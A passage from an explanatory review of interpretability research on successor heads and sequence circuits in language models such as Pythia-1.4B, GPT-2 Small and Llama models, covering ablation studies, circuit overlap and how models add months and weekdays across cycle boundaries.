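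The evidence on successor heads is of this stronger, interventional kind. It includes the edits to the mod-10 features and the periodic neurons in MLP0. To find those neurons, Gould and colleagues switched off each neuron in turn for the numbers from 0 to 99 and measured how much this lowered the successor's probability after the head processed the result. Among the 16 neurons with the largest effect, the most common period was ten.

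## What the same head does on ordinary text

The experiments so far mostly used hand-picked tokens. Ordinary text has relatively few numbers and dates, so an incrementing head might rarely be useful there, or might be useful mainly for something else. To find out, Gould and colleagues ran Pythia-1.4B on 128 passages of 512 tokens and measured how much L12H0 helped with each of the roughly 65,000 next-token predictions. The passages came from the Pile, the large public collection of text on which the Pythia models were trained.

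### Measuring the head's contribution

The study used direct-effect mean ablation, which replaces the head's output with its average only in the final sum passed to the unembedding. The eleven layers after L12H0 still receive the original output, so any change in the correct token's logit reflects the head's direct contribution and excludes its effects through later layers.

Gould and colleagues identified two kinds of position. In a "winning" case, L12H0 affects the prediction of the correct token more than any other attention head. In a loss-reducing case, the head lowers the model's loss, so ablating it makes the prediction worse. A head can win with a tiny effect if the other heads have even smaller ones, and it can reduce the loss substantially without winning if another head reduces it more.

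The loss at one position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct token. Raising that probability from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the loss by 0.69, but raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 lowers it by only 0.12. Adding up a head's loss reductions therefore gives most weight to tokens the model would predict poorly without the head. A head that helps with a few difficult numbers can reduce the total loss as much as one that helps slightly with hundreds of easy words.

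### Four behaviours

Most of the cases fell into four groups. The copying example is invented, and the others come from the study.

| Behaviour | The correct token is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Succession | the successor of a token in the text | "14- and" → "15" |
| Acronym | made of the initials of earlier words | "Microsoft Test Manager (" → "MT" |
| Greater-than | a later member of the sequence, but not the successor | "first" → "third" |
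| Copying | a token that is already in the text | "Dr Patel … Dr" → "Patel" |

Succession accounted for 38.2% of the reduction in loss. Acronyms, greater-than and copying together accounted for about 33%, and the remaining 28.7% fitted none of these four categories. Succession was therefore the largest single use of the head, but most of the benefit came from its other uses. Researchers call a head like this polysemantic, meaning it does several distinct jobs.

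Some of the four behaviours are more distinct than others. Greater-than is probably a by-product of succession, since the head's weights already favour later members of a sequence over earlier ones. Copying is the easiest label to apply by mistake, because many correct tokens in a 512-token passage have already appeared in it. The acronym behaviour is the most surprising, because nothing in the succession dataset would lead anyone to expect it.

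In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained an autoencoder on the combined output of the heads in each layer of GPT-2 Small. In layer 9 they found features that respond to sequences of numbers, dates and letters and promote the next item. These features put much of their weight on L9H1, the model's successor head. One feature responds when "16" has appeared earlier and most strongly promotes "17". The passages that activate it most include a numbered list of court cases, footnote markers and a sports schedule.

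They also include the phrase "aged 16 to 43", where the feature wrongly promotes "17" after "to". A similar passage goes from "Sept. 16" to "Sept. 19". If the successor head in Pythia-1.4B behaves the same way, it must often promote a successor that doesn't come next. The loss-reducing cases exclude these mistakes because they include only positions where the head helped. The 38.2% therefore describes what the head is useful for, not how often it increments.

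In these passages the number is rarely the last token before the prediction. In "14- and", a hyphen and a word come after "14", so the head has to attend back to it. Xu searched on the assumption that a successor head attends from the last token to itself. In Pythia 1B, the top candidate gave 91% of its attention to the previous token and 7% to the last one. Attending to the last token may suit a bare list such as "Monday Tuesday Wednesday", but a head that did only this would be of little use in most prose.

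### Direct, indirect and total effects

Direct-effect ablation doesn't measure the head's effects through later layers, so Gould and colleagues repeated the analysis with other kinds of ablation. If *h* is the head's output and *R*(*h*) is everything else in the final residual stream, the unembedding receives *h* + *R*(*h*) without ablation. *R* depends on *h* because later layers use the head's output. Each kind of ablation replaces *h* with some *q* in one or both terms.

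| Ablation | What the unembedding receives | Succession's share |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, with the average output | *q* + *R*(*h*) | 38.2% |
| Direct, with an output from other text | *q* + *R*(*h*) | 33% |
| Total, with the average output | *q* + *R*(*q*) | 27% |
| Indirect | *h* + *R*(*q*) | about 6% |

The second row shows resampling, which replaces the head's output with its output from other text. Unlike an average output, which carries little specific information, this replacement may promote unrelated tokens and make the model's predictions worse. Succession's share still stayed close to its original value, so the main result does not depend much on the choice of replacement.

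The drop to about 6% under indirect ablation is more informative because it suggests that L12H0 mostly writes the successor directly to the output, and that later layers use the head's output mainly for other purposes. However, this share doesn't measure the size of the indirect effect, which could be small overall, or large and made up almost entirely of other behaviours.

The share under total ablation helps to choose between these possibilities. Apart from the final normalization, the direct and indirect changes to the logits add up exactly to the total change. If the reductions in loss added up in the same way, the 27% would be a weighted average of 38.2% and 6%. About 65% of the head's whole effect would then be direct and 35% indirect, so the indirect effect would be far from negligible. Yet the direct path would still provide about 92% of the benefit from succession:

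(0.65 × 38.2%) ÷ 27% ≈ 92%

This is only a rough estimate, because losses do not add up exactly and each kind of ablation identifies a different set of loss-reducing cases. It still supports using the effective OV circuit to study succession in this head, since that circuit also leaves out later layers. The balance may differ in GPT-2 Small, where Lan and colleagues attribute the larger role to MLP9.

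### The numbered-list test

Numbered lists are an obvious use for a successor head. The model has to find the last item's number, which may be many words back, and add one. Gould and colleagues tested Pythia-1.4B on 64 such prompts, and L12H0 was the winning head in all of them.

The model has 384 attention heads, so this result can't be luck. If we treat the 64 prompts as a random sample, 64 wins out of 64 imply that the head would probably win on at least 95% of similar prompts. The successor score assumes that the head is already attending to the right token, but in this test the head had to attend to the number among other text.

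A ranking can't show whether the model needs the head. Suppose that "4" is the correct next number and that its logit is 5 higher than any other token's. If L12H0 contributes 1.5 of that lead and no other head contributes more than 1, L12H0 ranks first. But without its direct contribution, the model would still predict "4", with a lead of 3.5. The ranking also compares only attention heads, so an MLP layer could contribute more than the top-ranked head. And because it counts only direct effects, it omits the contribution of an earlier head that finds the number and passes it on.

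Elhelo and Geva removed 56 year-promoting heads from Pythia 12B at once, which tested whether the heads were necessary as a group but not individually. Accuracy on control tasks that called for other relations fell only from 0.83 to 0.79, so the removal had not simply broken the model. This result doesn't rule out other functions for the heads, because Elhelo and Geva chose control tasks that shared few heads with the year task.

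### Why succession and acronyms might share a head

Acronyms seem to require a successor head to keep a letter the same instead of incrementing it. The head should promote "U" when given the letter "T", but it has to promote a token that contains "T" when given the word "Test". The same OV matrix handles both cases, so the first letter of a word must reach it in a different form from a letter standing alone.

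Nobody has established why the two jobs share a head, but there are at least two plausible reasons. One is that the jobs rarely conflict, because an open bracket after a capitalized name calls for an acronym, while a list or a range calls for a number. The head can therefore attend to different tokens in each case and respond to different features in them. The other is that both jobs involve writing letters. The head already has to write letters to step through the alphabet, and training might reuse that ability for initials. If so, the directions that L12H0 writes for "T" should be similar whether its input is "S" or "Test", which researchers could check from the weights.

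The combination may also need no special explanation, because most heads seem to do several things. Kissane and colleagues inspected the ten features most closely tied to each of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads. All ten were clearly related for only 14 heads, so they estimated that about 90% of the heads are polysemantic. Their annotator was strict about what counted as related, which may have raised the figure. But they confirmed one case without using features. L10H2 copies digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and also completes web addresses. Ablating it affected the loss more than ablating any other head in its layer, on test sets for both tasks.

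Sharing appears less common in larger models. Elhelo and Geva sorted their twenty relations into four categories: algorithmic, knowledge, linguistic and translation. Of the heads that implemented at least one relation, 38% covered more than one category in GPT-2 XL, 20% in Pythia 12B and 11% in Llama-3.1 70B. A shortage of heads in smaller models doesn't explain this well, because Pythia 6.9B has fewer heads than GPT-2 XL (1,024 against 1,200), yet its proportion was also 20%.

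These categories would not reveal a head that handles both succession and acronyms, because finding a word's first letter and finding the next year are separate relations that could fall in the same category. Removing the heads that implement "word to first letter", one of the twenty relations, lowered Pythia 12B's accuracy on that task from 0.91 to 0.34. Elhelo and Geva released their scores for every head, so it would be easy to check whether the heads that find first letters also increment years.

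In GPT-2 Small, the successor head, L9H1, does not seem to be important for predicting acronyms. In *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) studied invented three-letter acronyms such as "The Wreck Vibe Zipper (WVZ" and identified a circuit of eight heads that does not include L9H1. The model did the task slightly better when they replaced the outputs of all the other heads with averages. They did not examine incrementing, so the study's only evidence about successor heads is that L9H1 is not in the acronym circuit.

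The task was also easier than the Pythia example in one respect. García-Carrasco and colleagues chose words that GPT-2 splits after the first letter, such as "Wreck", which becomes "W" and "reck", so the model could copy each initial from a separate token. Common words such as "Test" are usually single tokens, so the model must have learned which letter they begin with. L9H1 might still help with acronyms of single-token words. Until someone tests this, the evidence linking succession to acronyms comes mainly from L12H0 in Pythia-1.4B.

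In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to break heads into simpler parts, citing the mixed behaviour of successor heads as a reason. They replaced the 12 heads in each layer of Pythia-160M with about 6,000 small units and trained these to reproduce the layer's output, with only 64 active for any token. One unit in layer 6 attends to the previous number and predicts the next one. A unit in layer 5 attends to a bracket and the words before it and predicts their abbreviation.

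Pythia-160M may not keep the two jobs in separate heads. In layer 6, He and colleagues also list several units that handle abbreviations in brackets, and these units could come from the same original head as the successor unit. Units and heads also match only loosely, since about half the units come mainly from one head and the rest combine two or more.

The design also splits a head's work across units, because each unit can write in only one direction, with varying strength. A unit that promotes "15" after "14" cannot promote "Tuesday" after "Monday" unless it promotes both tokens every time. A full successor head would have to appear as many units even if it did nothing but increment, so finding separate units for numbers and acronyms is weak evidence that the model handles them separately.

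## How the head works with the rest of the model to continue a sequence

In the prompt "Kyle was born in February. Bob was born in March. Madison was born in", the last token is "in", which has no successor. To predict "April", the model has to detect that the months form a sequence, find the latest one and bring it to the final position. It also has to give a month a higher probability than the many other words that can follow "born in". A successor head does only part of this by incrementing the month, and it has to attend to "March" to do so.

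Lan and colleagues identified the components of GPT-2 Small that handle such prompts. These include L9H1, the model's successor head, and heads that find sequence members and pass them on. But the researchers attribute the increment itself mainly to MLP9, the feed-forward stage right after L9H1.

### Pruning the model to a circuit

They used 1,536 prompts each for numerals, number words and months, with members from 1 to 12. The surrounding words were the same in all three tasks, so some numeral prompts read oddly, as in "Ham bought in 2". To measure performance, they compared the successor with the latest member in the text:

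performance score = (logit of successor − logit of latest member, after ablation) ÷ (the same difference in the intact model)

Suppose the intact model puts "April" 4 logits above "March". If ablating a head shrinks the gap to 2.6, the score is 65%, a drop of 35%. The model still ranks "April" above "March", so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean wrong answers. When Xu ablated five heads in OLMo 1B on the greater-than task, a similar gap shrank by about 40%, but accuracy fell by only 0.6 percentage points.

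A component can also raise the score by making the latest member of the sequence less likely, without promoting the successor. The months circuit includes L10H7, the head that suppresses tokens already in the text. It probably helps by making "March" less likely, which doesn't require information about the next month.

Pruning starts with the whole model and works backward from the last layer, replacing one component's output at a time with its average over corrupted prompts. If the score stays at 80% or more, the component is permanently removed. Otherwise, it stays. A second sweep runs from the first layer to the last, and the sweeps alternate until one removes nothing. A similar procedure then prunes the connections between the remaining components. Lan and colleagues found that several slightly different circuits perform about equally well, but that the most important heads appear in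 most of them.

To corrupt a prompt, they replaced its sequence members with random ones of the same type, so "1 2 3" might become "8 1 4". The average outputs still carry the information that numbers stand in those positions, but not their order. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Counting in Distil-GPT2*, Teplica (2023) showed how much the choice of replacement can matter. Teplica tested Distil-GPT2, a six-layer relative of GPT-2 Small, on runs such as "147 148 149 150". When the replacement outputs came from another consecutive run, such as "325 326 327 328", six heads and the MLPs were enough to predict the next number 86% of the time. When they came from random numbers, a different head, L2H4, looked very important, although it had almost no effect with the consecutive replacements. L2H4 attends to the number one below the current one, so it probably helps to detect that the numbers are consecutive.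 Outputs from another consecutive run still carry that information, which would explain why the head seemed not to matter.

The GPT-2 Small study is closer to Teplica's random version, so its circuit should include heads that detect a sequence as well as heads that carry a particular member. Lan and colleagues also corrupted sequences by repeating and reordering members and found the same main components, but those corruptions break the order too.

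### What each head contributes

The table gives the drop in the performance score when each head is ablated from the pruned circuit. The figures in brackets are the drops when the rest of the model is intact.

| Head | Proposed role | Numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0H1 | responds to repeated tokens | 44% (5%) | 79% (92%) | 52% (30%) |
| L1H5 | finds members of the same type | 28% (14%) | 19% (38%) | not in circuit (13%) |
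| L4H4 | finds members that are in order | 33% (13%) | 34% (52%) | 73% (54%) |
| L7H11 | passes members to the last token | 42% (47%) | 45% (62%) | 45% (47%) |
| L9H1 | attends to the latest member | 35% (9%) | 28% (30%) | 43% (44%) |

L0H1 responds to repetition in general, and the prompts repeat the same phrase many times, so the head probably has little to do with sequences specifically.

Lan and colleagues distinguished the roles of L1H5 and L4H4 using prompts with months in order and numerals out of order. In L1H5, months attended to months and numerals to numerals. In L4H4, months attended to months, but numerals did not attend to one another. L4H4 seems to respond to order, while L1H5 responds only to type. Names did not attend to names in either head.

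L7H11 receives input from both of these heads. At most positions it attends to the previous token, but at the last position it attends to the sequence members, more to recent ones than early ones. L9H1 then attends strongly to only the latest member. The ablations show that L7H11 matters, but the claim that it acts as a carrier rests mostly on its attention pattern, which is weaker evidence.

The model seems to need such supporting heads even when they don't have to carry the latest member of the sequence to the last token. Xu's prompts were bare lists of five items, so the latest member was already there. In Pythia 1B, ablating the heads that attend to the previous token still lowered accuracy on these lists by 28 percentage points, from a baseline of 78.8%. Ablating the same heads did not affect the greater-than task, which requires reading only one year. Perhaps the heads matter for lists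 because they let the model compare neighbouring items.

Intact models can also compensate for a missing head. On numerals, ablating L9H1 lowers performance by 35% in the pruned circuit but only 9% in the full model. On months, the drop is almost the same in both. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model has learned backup paths for numerals, which would make sense because numerals are the most common of the three sequences.

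### How far the circuits overlap

The numerals circuit contains 14 heads, the number-word circuit 19 and the months circuit 13, and eight heads belong to all three. Only one head in the numerals circuit, L5H0, is missing from the number-word circuit. Lan and colleagues ran each circuit on all three tasks, with everything outside it ablated. As a control, they also ran the circuit that GPT-2 Small uses for indirect object identification, which means working out who receives something in a sentence with two names.

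| Circuit left intact | Numerals task | Number words task | Months task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 81% | 48% | 114% |
| Number words | 87% | 81% | 104% |
| Months | 44% | 32% | 80% |
| Indirect object | −7% | −16% | −9% |

Either number circuit is enough to continue a sequence of months, but the months circuit does badly on numbers. Scores can exceed 100% because some of the ablated components normally work against the right answer. The number-word circuit's success may come partly from its size, since it leaves more of the model intact. But size alone doesn't produce these results, because the control circuit has 26 heads and every MLP, yet its scores are negative, meaning that it ranks the latest member of the sequence above the successor.

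Hanna and colleagues had found a similar partial overlap in the same model. Their greater-than circuit kept only 67.8% of the model's performance when the prompt was a list of rising years instead of a sentence about a war. Adding MLP7 and two more heads raised this to 90.3%.

Models also reuse components across tasks that involve counting down. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) describes three heads in layer 18 that track how far a sentence is from its target length. One head's output is large early in the sentence, another's in the middle and the third's at the end, so no single head covers the whole count. In the GPT-2 Small circuit, by contrast, L9H1 appears in all three tasks regardless of the position in the sequence.

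### Whether L9H1 or MLP9 takes the step

The first evidence for MLP9 comes from the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to the residual stream partway through the model as though it were the final vector. In one prompt, four people are born in 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the model has to complete "born in" for a fifth. The top token was "order" after layer 4, "5" after layer 8 and "6" after layer 9. The top token changed from the latest member to its successor at layer 9 in 1,531 of the 1,536 numeral prompts, 1,495 of the month prompts and 1,396 of the number-word prompts. Lan and colleagues concluded that MLP9 is largely responsible for the step, and that L9H1 may only boost the answer or act as a backup.

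However, L9H1 is also in layer 9, so both components write to the stream between the readings after layers 8 and 9. The invented numbers below show the successor's lead over the latest member, in logits, under two explanations.

| Point in the model | The head takes the step | The MLP takes the step |
|---|---|---|
| After layer 8 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| After the heads of layer 9 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| After MLP9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

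The published readings correspond to the top and bottom rows, which are identical. Only a reading in the middle could distinguish the explanations, and Lan and colleagues did not report one.

Their ablations support MLP9 more clearly. The main text reports that ablating it reduces performance by over 90%, but the detailed results for the full model give 71% for numerals and 84% for number words and months. All of these drops are much larger than the 9% to 44% for L9H1. However, a large drop shows that a component is needed, not what it does. Ablating MLP0 reduces performance on the same three tasks by 63%, 96% and 85%, yet MLP0 prepares the tokens for later layers and does not produce their successors. MLP9 might likewise be needed because it amplifies an answer that the head supplies.

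MLP9 also cannot continue a sequence on its own. The indirect-object circuit includes MLP9 but scores below zero on all three tasks. That circuit lacks L4H4, L7H11 and L9H1, so MLP9 presumably never receives the latest member of the sequence in a usable form. This doesn't show that MLP9 needs L9H1 in particular.

The weights of L9H1 support the case for the head, since it usually promotes the next numeral when it attends fully to a number. The disagreement could partly reflect a difference between models, because the evidence that a successor head writes its answer directly to the output comes from L12H0 in Pythia-1.4B, while the evidence for MLP9 comes from GPT-2 Small. But this can't be the whole explanation, because L9H1 is in GPT-2 Small and its weights also increment.

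L9H1 may instead write a mixture of the latest member and its successor, which later MLPs sharpen. The head's weights do promote both. There is also good evidence that later MLPs read its output, at least on the greater-than task. Hanna and colleagues showed this for MLP9, and *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) reached a similar result for MLP10, using transcoders. The MLP10 features that varied most with the starting year received their strongest input through L9H1 from features for two-digit numbers. The same connections appeared in the weights, without any prompt, even though only 100 tokens in the model's vocabulary are two-digit numbers.

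On that task, researchers usually describe L9H1 as a head that identifies the year, not one that increments it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) still lists it that way, but adds no new evidence because its labels come from Hanna and colleagues. Their published plots of what the heads write cover heads in layers 7 and 8, not L9H1, which may well have been writing a mixture on that task too.

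The ablations count against the sharpening explanation for numerals. If MLP9 mainly amplified the output of L9H1, ablating L9H1 would also remove most of MLP9's contribution, so it should reduce performance nearly as much as ablating MLP9. But ablating L9H1 reduces performance by 9%, compared with 71% for MLP9. Either MLP9 gets the latest number from other heads, or other heads take over when L9H1 is missing. For months, the reductions are 44% and 84%, so L9H1 could be the source of about half of what MLP9 contributes.

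The head and the MLPs might also divide the work differently, with the head supplying the next place in the sequence and the MLPs turning it into the right kind of word. Given "February", L9H1 promotes "third" above any month, so something later has to favour "March". In the one example of such a late conversion, the top token for "six seven eight nine" was the numeral "10" after layer 9 and became "ten" only after layer 11. The 44% drop for months fits this idea, but it also fits the head writing straight to the output, because the performance score compares only two months and L9H1 tends to favour the next month over the others.

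Part of the step may come before layer 9. In the example about births, the top three tokens after layer 8 were "5", "6" and "4", so the successor was already second. The successor was also second for "8 9 10 11" and "May June July August". For "seven eight nine ten", the numeral "11" was second. Earlier components may have begun to promote the successor, or neighbouring members may just have similar vectors, so that a vector for "5" also gives "6" a high logit.

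Path patching could settle much of this, because it changes what one component sends to another and leaves the first component's other effects alone. One could corrupt only what L9H1 sends to MLP9, then only what it sends directly to the output, and compare how much each change hurts performance. Hanna and colleagues used this method on the greater-than task. Lan and colleagues used it to find connections on their sequence prompts, but they did not report how much of the head's effect goes through each route. Until someone measures that, the evidence better supports a joint role for L9H1 and MLP9 than either as the sole source of the step.

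Teplica's results from Distil-GPT2 also suggest that MLPs play a large role. A few neurons in the layer 4 MLP were several times more important for counting than any neuron in another layer. Ablating one of them, which has a period of five, lowered the probability of the right number by several percentage points. Two of the six important heads, L4H1 and L4H9, are also in layer 4. But Teplica did not test whether either head's weights increment, so it is unclear whether the model has a successor head that feeds these neurons.

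### Similar heads in Llama-2-7B

Lan and colleagues then looked for the same roles in Llama-2-7B, using a shorter version of the method with only one backward sweep and bare sequences of numerals from 1 to 9. They found three heads that stood out.

| Head | Proposed role | Numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L5H25 | finds members that are in order | 29% | 21% | 13% |
| L16H0 | unclear | 27% | 14% | 14% |
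| L20H17 | attends to the latest member | 57% | 40% | 27% |

Each percentage is the drop in the performance score when the head is ablated from the circuit for that task. Like L4H4 in GPT-2 Small, L5H25 stops linking sequence members when they are out of order. L20H17, the model's likely successor head, matters most in every task. L16H0 slightly resembles L7H11, but Lan and colleagues could not determine its function.

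The resemblance is looser than in GPT-2 Small. Each circuit has 80 to 100 components, and most of the model's 32 MLPs were necessary, so there is no clear counterpart to MLP9.

### Ablations on intervals, arithmetic and dates

Lan and colleagues tested whether the Llama-2-7B circuits matter beyond simple sequences by setting the outputs of all the heads in one circuit to zero and giving the model other problems. The table shows the percentage of 50 prompts that the model then got wrong.

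| Prompt | Numerals heads | Number-word heads | Month heads | 100 random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps of 1 | 96% | 100% | 98% | 3% |
| Steps of 2 | 96% | 100% | 100% | 7.7% |
| Steps of 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 28% |
| Steps of 10 | 96% | 100% | 100% | 4% |
| Steps of 100 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 8.2% |
| Two-digit addition | 98% | 100% | 100% | 32.8% |
| Two-digit subtraction | 96% | 92% | 94% | 20% |
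| One-digit addition | 62% | 46% | 92% | 15.6% |
| One-digit subtraction | 72% | 46% | 74% | 12.4% |

The difference from random heads is large, so the circuits clearly contain heads that the model needs for these problems. But each ablation removed 80 to 90 of the model's 1,024 heads, chosen because they matter for continuing a sequence. Many of these heads may do general jobs that almost any problem in this format requires, such as carrying tokens to the last position. Ablating a similar number of heads that matter for an unrelated task would be a fairer comparison. The results are also weak evidence about L20H17, since it was only one of the heads removed.

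Ablating the circuits disrupted one-digit sums less than two-digit sums. If the circuits contained the core of the model's addition mechanism, one-digit sums should fail just as reliably. The smaller effect suggests that much of the damage to two-digit sums came from making a harder task less reliable. Random ablations also did about twice as much harm to two-digit sums as to one-digit sums.

Lan and colleagues also asked the model to list the months of the year. With the month heads ablated, it gave February and August twice and skipped several months. With the numerals heads ablated, it stopped at June. With 86 random heads ablated, it kept the right order in 47 of 50 trials. One might expect the repetition if the model could no longer track its position in the list, but they tested only one question.

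Their tests on date problems ablated only L5H25, L16H0 and L20H17, so they come closer to testing the successor head. Before the ablation, the model had answered all of the test questions correctly. On questions such as which month comes nine months after August, ablating the three heads made 37.2% of the answers wrong, compared with 12.6% for three random heads. On questions such as the date 26 days after August 19, the figures were 24.4% and 9.2%.

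These effects are real but modest. Removing the three heads spoiled about 16 of the 43 month answers and about 10 of the 41 date answers, compared with about 5 and 4 for random heads. Lan and colleagues had started with 100 prompts of each type and kept those that the model got right, but they suspected that it was not very confident even on these. Removing almost any heads can easily spoil a low-confidence answer.

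The wrong dates were often only a few days off. For the question about August 19, the model gave September 12 instead of September 14. It kept the order of the months and roughly the right distance, but lost some precision in the sum.

Ablating only one of the three heads left the month answers intact, so L20H17 was not essential on its own. The exception was the Spanish sequence "uno dos tres", which the model could no longer continue when either L20H17 or L16H0 was ablated. The model failed to continue "seis siete ocho" only when a much larger set of heads was removed.

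## Steps larger than one and sequences that wrap round

A successor head moves one place along a sequence. To answer "What month is six months after August?", a model has to move six places and pass the end of the year. It can't do this by applying a successor head six times, because each head runs only once at each position when the model predicts the next token.

A model could work out which month is six months after August in a single pass by either of two methods. If it stores the months on a circle, 30 degrees apart, then August is at 240 degrees. Six months add 180 degrees, which makes 420, the same direction as 60 degrees, where February is. This method needs no extra step to go past the end of the year. The other method is ordinary addition. August is 8, and 8 + 6 = 14, but the model must then convert 14 to February.

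The best evidence so far, from Llama-3.1-8B, favours the second method. The first looked natural because language models arrange the months in a circle.

### The circles of days and months

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that need more than one direction to represent. They grouped similar sparse-autoencoder directions and plotted the vectors reconstructed from each group. In GPT-2 Small, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each lay in order around a circle. Mistral 7B had circles for the days of the week and the months.

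They then tested three models on questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". An answer counted as correct if the model gave the right day or month a higher logit than any other day or month.

| Model | Weekday questions right, out of 49 | Month questions right, out of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

Guessing would give about 7 and 12 correct answers. GPT-2 Small has both the circles and a successor head, L9H1, so neither is enough for larger steps.

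In the two larger models, Engels and colleagues moved the starting day or month to a different point on its circle and replaced the rest of the vector with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole vector for the new day or month. The edit stopped working around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the starting day or month to the end of the prompt. Engels and colleagues concluded that the models use the circles to compute the answer. The experiment supports only the narrower claim that later layers read the starting point from the circle. Those layers could then find the answer by rotating that point or by converting it to a number and adding.

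Karkada and colleagues derived the circle of months from word statistics alone, so it is not surprising to find a circle in a model that doesn't calculate with it. *When Do Composition Errors Change Decisions?* (2026) reports a further example in Qwen3-0.6B. In an early layer, a linear map could turn the vector for one weekday into the vector for a later one almost perfectly, and two such maps in a row closely matched the map for the combined step. Yet the model answered only 31% of simple weekday questions correctly, compared with 14% for guessing. SmolLM3-3B answered 96% of them correctly, but only 36% when the question involved two steps in succession. The study concludes that maps of this kind summarize the model's vectors and have some influence on its answers, but are not the method it uses.

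Engels and colleagues also suggested that the weekday circle represents time continuously, because "very early on Monday" shifted the vector towards Sunday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found a similar shift in Llama-3.1-8B, but it was at most about 6 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. When they moved the vector for "Wednesday" halfway to the next day in a prompt about a train's departure, the predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move in a direction off the circle changed it by one to two hours. The weekdays therefore look more like seven separate points than a continuous circle. The model could still rotate by whole days, since every such rotation ends on one of the seven points.

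### Finding where the model combines the month and the number

Feucht and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B questions about months, weekdays and hours, with steps of up to two full cycles, and compared these with sums such as "6+8=". They mainly used interchange interventions, in which they ran the model on two prompts, copied part of the internal vector from the first run into the second, and checked whether the answer changed as a hypothesis predicted.

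Suppose the first prompt requires the month six months after October, and the second requires the month two months after April. If the copied part holds only the starting month, the second run should output "December", two months after October. If it holds only the number of months, the output should be "October", six months after April. If it holds the result, the second run should output the first prompt's answer, "April".

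To find the relevant parts, the researchers trained small sets of directions so that swaps along them had the predicted effect, then tested the directions on new pairs of prompts. At the last position, just before the MLP of layer 18, eight directions out of 4,096 were enough to swap the starting month 93% of the time. Another eight swapped the number of months 97.5% of the time. Just after that MLP, swapping the starting month succeeded about 80 percentage points less often, while swapping the result succeeded 85% of the time. The MLP appears to take in the two inputs and produce the result. The same change occurred at that layer for weekdays, hours and plain sums.

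### Whether the result is 14 or February

These swaps do not show whether the vector for "six months after August" encodes February or the number 14 after layer 18. Feucht and colleagues distinguished the two by copying results between month questions and addition problems. They had trained the directions on each task separately, so the training could not have made the directions work across tasks.

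The researchers first copied the result of "6+8=" into a question about months. If the model represents month results as numbers, it should answer "February", because 14 wraps round to the second month, whatever the question's correct answer was. It usually did, about as often as it normally got month questions with sums of the same size right. The success rate was at least 40% for all three kinds of cyclic question. In the month and weekday questions, the model did not print "14", so its later layers must have converted the number into a month or day.

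Copying in the other direction, from month questions into unrelated sums, gives stronger evidence that the model doesn't store the result only as a point on a circle of twelve months. August is month 8, and when the result of "six months after August" was copied into an unrelated sum, the model tended to answer 14. Two questions with the answer "March", one with a sum of 3 and the other with a sum of 15, produced different numbers, even though 3 and 15 are the same point on the circle. The copying never made a month more likely as the answer to the sum.

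The experiment also worked for questions that the model got wrong. When asked which month comes twenty months after October, it gave the wrong month, but copying its hidden result into an addition problem could produce 30, which is 10 + 20. The hidden sum was correct in 63% of interventions on these questions. Many of the model's mistakes therefore seem to come after the addition, when it has to turn a number above twelve into a month. The overall success rate was also just over 60%, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high as successes.

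A third test used linear probes trained only on sums. For "four months after March", Feucht and colleagues changed the encoded sum from 7 to 6, which should make the model answer "June" instead of "July". Such edits worked well on average, but they mostly failed on "three months after January" and mostly succeeded on "seven months after January". Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account of the work, calls the story "compelling, but incomplete" because the circles had to be exaggerated tenfold. The systematic tests on months used only target sums from 1 to 12, so the edits provide little evidence about wrapping.

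### The cost of wrapping round

Feucht and colleagues found a large difference in how hard it is for the model to work out four months after November and four months after January. If the model rotated around a circle, the two should be equally easy.

| Questions about | Accuracy when the answer falls within the cycle | Accuracy when it wraps round |
|---|---|---|
| Months | 100% | 55% |
| Weekdays | 95% | 65% |
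| Hours | 100% | 61% |

Some of the gap arises because larger steps wrap more often, and the model is worse at larger steps anyway. But the gap remains when the step is no more than twelve months. The model got about 82% of those 144 questions right. It got all 66 that stay within the year, so it must have got about two thirds of the 78 that wrap.

The wording of the question also matters. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, gave Llama 3.1 8B the same 144 combinations in the form "Let's do some calendar math. Four months from January is", and it answered 95% correctly. Even if every error fell on a question that wraps round, the model got about 71 of those 78 right. Their scoring was more lenient, because it compared only the twelve months and ignored other possible outputs. Still, the model's difficulty with wrapping varies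 with the wording, and it is weaker evidence for addition than the hidden sums are.

### When the circle returns

The circle is involved in this process mainly before and after the addition. In Llama-3.1-8B, the starting day or month lies on a circle at its own token position throughout the model. At the last token position, Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, although the answer was present by layer 18.

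Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, edited the same model at layer 28. When they moved its vector around the weekday circle from Monday to Thursday, the most likely answer passed through Tuesday and Wednesday. When they moved it in a straight line across the middle, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours. The circle therefore affects the answer at this late stage. But Gupta and colleagues found that movement around the circle at layer 2 had little effect near each day and changed the output rapidly in between. The path at layer 28 may be smooth mostly because that layer is close to the output.

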